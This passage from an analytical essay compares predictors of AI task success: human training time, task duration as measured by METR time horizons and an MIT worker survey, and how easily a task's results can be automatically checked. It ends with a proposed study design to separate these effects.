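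The researchers should sample tasks in proportion to the working time people spend on them, so that cleaning and lifting appear as often as they do in the economy. They would also need to ask how long each task takes to learn, because a new paralegal can learn to number exhibits in an afternoon, whatever the occupation's Job Zone.

The researchers would need about 2,200 tasks with short training and 2,200 with long training to have a good chance of detecting a gap as small as Anthropic's, 70% against 66%. For a gap of 20 points, they would need about 100 of each.

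GDPval would be a cheap place to start, because its tasks already have recorded durations and experts have graded models' work on 220 of them. Wan and colleagues estimate that the expert reviews needed to build the collection cost more than $500,000. It would cost far less to ask the experts who wrote the tasks how long a new recruit takes to learn each one. The 220 graded tasks are enough to detect a gap of about 20 points.

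That would answer the question only for work on a computer. Testing physical tasks requires robots and people's homes or workplaces, so a first round might cover a few dozen tasks, chosen to include some that take days to learn and others that take years. Making a hotel bed and soldering a pipe joint would be a reasonable first pair, because both are short physical tasks, but a person learns the first in a day and the second over months of practice.

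## Task length and ease of machine training as rival predictors

Two other features of a task could predict whether AI succeeds at it. One is how long the task takes a person, not counting the time spent learning to do it. The other is how easily a developer can train a model on the task by scoring thousands of the model's attempts. Researchers have tested duration much more thoroughly, because they can time people and run models on the same tasks.

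### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known data. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a trading program run 30 times faster on graphics processors takes eight hours, and the longest task takes 30 hours. A program scores every attempt.

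METR then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, in more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so two successes of 30 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes. For 21 tasks that nobody had attempted, the researchers estimated the time. They ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its results:

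P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, and h is the model's time horizon. The steepness β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one for the adult survey, with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

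OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models reach 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On that curve, o3 completes 80% of 22-minute tasks, 50% of 110-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks. These are human working times, and METR ignores how long the model takes.

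Someone who cannot program would need years to finish an eight-hour programming task, nearly all of it spent learning. METR times people who already have the relevant skills, so its time horizon leaves out human training time by design. Smaller differences in what people already know also affect how long a task takes. When METR timed people fixing problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

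### How well length predicts success

Across the 170 tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. This relation is much stronger than any between training time and AI performance, partly because the tasks ranged from seconds to 30 hours. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would distinguish naming a file type from a week's engineering.

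Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a later version of the data with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They allowed the relation between task length and difficulty to be curved instead of assuming a straight line. Length predicted difficulty well overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

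They also found that a model's repeated runs on a task have the same result more often than length alone would predict. If only length mattered, all of the runs would match in about 60% of cases, but they matched in 83%. So a model with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks succeeds on some of them nearly every time and fails on others nearly every time, and something other than length separates the two groups.

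METR is best known for finding that the longest time horizon of any model doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

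The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. Nearly half of the timed attempts on METR's longer tasks failed, and the standard calculation ignores them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

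### What workers say about AI's answers

Software tasks are a narrow sample of work. The MIT survey mentioned earlier, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covers far more occupations. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to select O\*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each task and had five of 41 models answer each example. People with experience of the work said how long the task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. The survey collected more than 60,000 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

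A rating of 1 to 3 means the answer is not useful, and 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing. A 7 means a manager would accept it without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Of the answers, 60% received a 7 or higher, 49.7% received an 8 or higher, and 27% received a 9.

Success fell slowly as tasks got longer. The log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length. At a success rate of 60%, the log-odds are about 0.41, and subtracting 0.27 leaves 0.14, or a success rate of 53%. An AI that succeeds at 60% of jobs that take an hour and a half would therefore succeed at about 53% of jobs that take two days.

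METR's curve is far steeper than MIT's. In METR's data, making a task five times as long lowers a model's success rate from 80% to 50%. With the MIT slope, the same change would lower it to 77%.

Success falls so slowly with task length here that a time horizon means little. Raising a model's success rate from 53% to 60% at every length would multiply its horizon by ten. This is why Mertens and colleagues find that the feasible task length doubles every 2.7 months while the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. They prefer the failure rate, which is also the better measure of how much improvement an office would notice. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

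### Why one curve is steep and the other nearly flat

The two studies differ in almost everything except the formula.

| | METR, 2025 | MIT survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Written work from nearly all occupations |
| Usual source of human time | Timed attempts | Workers' own reports |
| Who judges success | A program | Experienced workers |
| What the AI produces | Whatever the task needs, using software tools | One answer of up to 700 words |
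| Main omissions | Work that a program cannot score | Using files and software, and working with other people |

METR's very short tasks do not explain the gap. Mertens and colleagues measured METR's slope in the same units as their own and got −1.08, or −0.99 without the shortest tasks.

Errors in the reported times would flatten the MIT curve, because tasks wrongly reported as long would be mixed with tasks that really are long. But these errors could explain the whole gap only if the typical report were wrong by a factor of 5.5. That seems too large to come from ordinary differences between workers, since the spread between METR's professionals is closer to a factor of 2.3.

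The form of the tasks probably matters more. Errors build up over the steps of a long software project, as they do in practical exam tasks. The prompts for the MIT tasks had to contain all the necessary information. A worker may need a week for a report because they have to gather facts from ten places, but the AI was given those facts and wrote a page or so, which left out some of the work that makes the task long.

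Rating errors may also make the AI's success rate appear to fall less with task length than it does. Suppose the true rate is 90% on short tasks and 30% on long ones, and raters misjudge a quarter of all answers in each direction. The observed rates would be 70% and 40%, half the true gap. Mertens and colleagues think such noise is unlikely to matter much, but even GDPval's careful graders often disagreed with one another.

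Data from inside AI companies fall between the two curves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's news report *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a researcher two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to criticise forecasts based on time horizons. One such forecast is that in September 2026 the best models will succeed 80% of the time on tasks 26.7 hours long. Naam calculates that this length is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure, which would be about 12 minutes.

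In OpenAI's figures, success falls from 80% to 46% as task length increases 15-fold, from 12 minutes to three hours. On METR's curve it would fall to about 28%, and on the MIT curve to 74%. This comparison is rough because the OpenAI figures may not cover the same models and months. Naam's criticism applies more to the forecast than to METR, because the 26.7 hours comes from converting Epoch AI's benchmark index into a horizon. Some of the in-house tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over is likely to be disappointed.

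### Length and training in the MIT results

The MIT survey also gives success rates by job family, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The repair figure covers only the written part of a mechanic's job. Four of the families are useful to compare because two have short tasks and two have long ones.

| Job family | Average task length | Answers usable without edits |
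|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 63.9% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 3.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Construction and extraction | 12.1 hours | 68.4% |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 49.8% |

AI did equally well on healthcare and office tasks despite the difference in training time, which counts against training time as a predictor. AI did much worse on legal tasks than on construction tasks, and lawyers train longer than most construction workers, which counts in its favour. Task length explains the similar results for healthcare and office tasks but not the gap between legal and construction tasks. With a slope of −0.27, AI's performance should fall by about three percentage points from the average office task to the average legal task, but it fell by 14.

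The relation between task length and success also varies between occupational families. In about half of them, success fell clearly as tasks got longer, most steeply in personal care and in architecture and engineering. In the others, including legal work, the slope could not be distinguished from zero. The rule "AI fails at long tasks" therefore holds in some occupations and may be useless in others. Neither predictor on its own explains the poor legal results. The likely explanation is a third feature, such as how hard it is to judge whether a legal answer is right.

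### Estimating human time from AI results

Timing professionals is expensive, especially for long tasks. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid it by applying two-parameter item response theory to the results of many models on several benchmarks. This gave every task a difficulty based only on which models solved it. They then compared these difficulties with METR's recorded human times.

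Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and human time rose by a factor of 2.26 with each extra unit of difficulty. If a task takes a person an hour, a task two units harder should take about five hours (2.26²). Liu and colleagues used this rule to estimate human times for other benchmarks and found that the task length at which the best models succeed half the time doubled about every six months.

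On Cybench, a set of security challenges with recorded human solving times, the rule's estimates were between half and twice the real time for 92% of the tasks, but they explained only 45% of the variation. This check left out every challenge that no model had solved. The rule did better than two language models that guessed the times from the task descriptions.

BRIDGE works best on tasks that resemble METR's. On GDPval and a set of machine learning competitions, success fell much more gradually with estimated time. Those estimates came from the AI results, so they cannot show whether human time predicts AI difficulty in such work. GDPval includes recorded durations for its tasks, and comparing these with BRIDGE's estimates would test whether it does.

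The same procedure could test training time as a predictor. Nguyen and Fithian describe the general method, which is to estimate each task's difficulty from AI results and then see how well some outside fact about the task predicts it. A researcher could replace the time a person takes to do the task with the months a recruit needs to learn it, and see whether estimated difficulty still rises with it.

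### Tasks that a computer can check

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Every attempt needs a score, which suggests that AI should improve fastest on tasks that are easy to score automatically.

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, argued in a widely read post of November 2025 that models trained through repeated attempts and rewards automate tasks whose results can be verified. Older software, he wrote, automates tasks that a programmer can specify. For the training to work, the model must be able to restart after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one.

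A coding task usually meets all three conditions. A computer can restore the original files in a second, run ten thousand attempts overnight and test every result. Repairing a leaking pipe in someone's kitchen meets none of them. A business strategy also falls short, because a company can't return to the same starting point to try another one, and people may still disagree about whether it worked after two years of results.

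The argument updates the account by Autor and colleagues, in which computers take over tasks whose rules people can write down. Nobody can write complete rules for proving a theorem, but a program can check a finished proof, and AI now does research-level mathematics. Mathematicians train for years and a proof can take months, so predictions based on either human training time or task duration would have placed this work among the last that AI would learn to do.

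METR's November update provides similar evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress clearly sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify.

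Some of the evidence is less clear. In OpenAI's own work, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model to produce answers). Inference code seems easy to verify, because it can be tested for correct output and speed. The coding tasks may simply have been longer. Or a verifiable task may still be hard if the model rarely earns a reward to learn from.

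### An index of what reinforcement learning could teach

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, turned the idea into a rating for every occupation in O\*NET. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged 17,951 tasks. It first decided whether a task needs a physical body. Those that do, 43.9% of the total, scored zero. It then rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight features:

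- how clearly someone can verify the result
- whether a computer can simulate the setting cheaply
- how much of the relevant information is visible
- how much the task varies from case to case
- how long the chain of decisions is
- how soon and how precisely feedback arrives
- whether software can reach the tools
- whether the work leaves something that others can inspect

With S for the average of the eight ratings, a task's score is

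Score = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

An average rating of 7.3 therefore gives a score of 70. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Suppose a job has one office task that scores 70, with an importance of 4, and one physical task that scores 0, with an importance of 2. The job's score is (4 × 70 + 2 × 0) / 6, or about 47.

Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Forty-seven occupations scored zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and hotel cleaners. Hotel cleaning scores zero by assumption because the index covers only training in software, so the results are consistent with Moravec's paradox but don't test it.

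Across all occupations, the index had a correlation of 0.91 with the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Much of this agreement comes from physical tasks, which both measures score low. Among non-physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38, and it was −0.10 when human raters supplied the exposure scores. For office work, then, whether AI could save time today is nearly unrelated to whether a developer could train it to do the job.

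Editors, physicists and writers have high exposure and low trainability, because a chatbot speeds up their work but nobody can automatically score the quality of an essay. Power plant operators, railway conductors and air traffic controllers have low exposure and high trainability. They handle little text, but instruments show the effects of their actions immediately and a simulator can stand in for the real system.

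Training time has no simple relation to this index. Trainability rises from 37 for entry-level positions to 43 for mid-career positions, then drops to 34 for executives. Salary had no clear relation to trainability once the analysis controlled for seniority. Seniority is not the same as the time needed to learn a job, but a steady fall in trainability with seniority would have better supported the argument from training time.

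The index is a set of judgements by a language model, and no AI attempted any of the tasks. Two other models gave almost the same ratings, with correlations of about 0.97 across occupations, but this shows only that similar models apply the instructions in similar ways. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave the comparison of the scores with actual automation to later work.

### Using several features at once

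Training time, task length and trainability may all help predict AI performance. In METR's data, messiness helps predict success in addition to length. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Success rose at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, so messiness seems to delay progress without stopping it.

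Forecasting from several features requires an estimate of how much each one contributes when the others stay the same. That is difficult to get from ordinary jobs because the features occur together. Work that people learn slowly, for example, is often also long and hard to check. Tasks that have some of these features but not others make it easier to separate their effects. All four tasks in the next table are done on a screen, so physical difficulty doesn't affect the comparison.

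| | A person learns it in days | A person learns it in years |
|---|---|---|
| It takes minutes to do | Match an invoice to its purchase order | Interpret a routine electrocardiogram |
| It takes weeks to do | Copy a warehouse's paper stock records into a database | Write an appeal in a complicated lawsuit |

The invoice should be easy for AI and the appeal hard whether training time or task duration matters more, so testing those two tasks wouldn't show which is the better predictor. Testing the stock records and the electrocardiogram would help, because AI should do better on the stock records if training time matters more and better on the electrocardiogram if duration does.

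Trainability gives a third answer. A program can check an invoice or a stock record against the original, and a hospital can check a reading against the patient's later diagnosis. The appeal has no comparable check, because a judge may reject a good one. AI should therefore learn the first three tasks early and the appeal late.

To separate ease of machine training from task length and human training, each box needs one task that is easy to train a machine on and one that is hard. A mathematical proof that a program can check could join the appeal, since both take weeks of work and years of training. A sympathy note to a bereaved colleague could join the invoice, since it also takes minutes and little instruction, but no program can tell whether the note will comfort anyone.

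Researchers could add one more term to the equation for the proposed dataset, in which T is training time and D is task duration. Let V be 1 if a program can check the result and 0 if it cannot:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log T + γ log D + δP + εV

A study could use 200 screen tasks, 25 for each combination of short or long training, short or long duration, and checkable or uncheckable results. The test of each predictor would use all 200 tasks, comparing 100 with the other 100, which is the number needed per group to detect a gap of about 20 points. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another, for example whether duration matters less when the result is checkable, would take about four times as many tasks.

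Professionals should mark all 200 results, including those that a program could check. A program marks METR's tasks, which are all checkable, while people mark the MIT tasks, which are mostly open-ended, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether the type of task or the type of marker matters. The main test would be to fit the equation on some occupations, predict AI's success in others, and see how much worse the predictions are without each term.

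Researchers could first join two existing datasets, without new AI runs, to test whether trainability predicts the MIT survey's ratings after accounting for task length. The survey has ratings and reported lengths for 12,078 examples of O\*NET tasks, and the reinforcement learning index has scores for nearly every task in O\*NET. For training time, they could start with Job Zones and later ask the survey's workers how long each task takes to learn.
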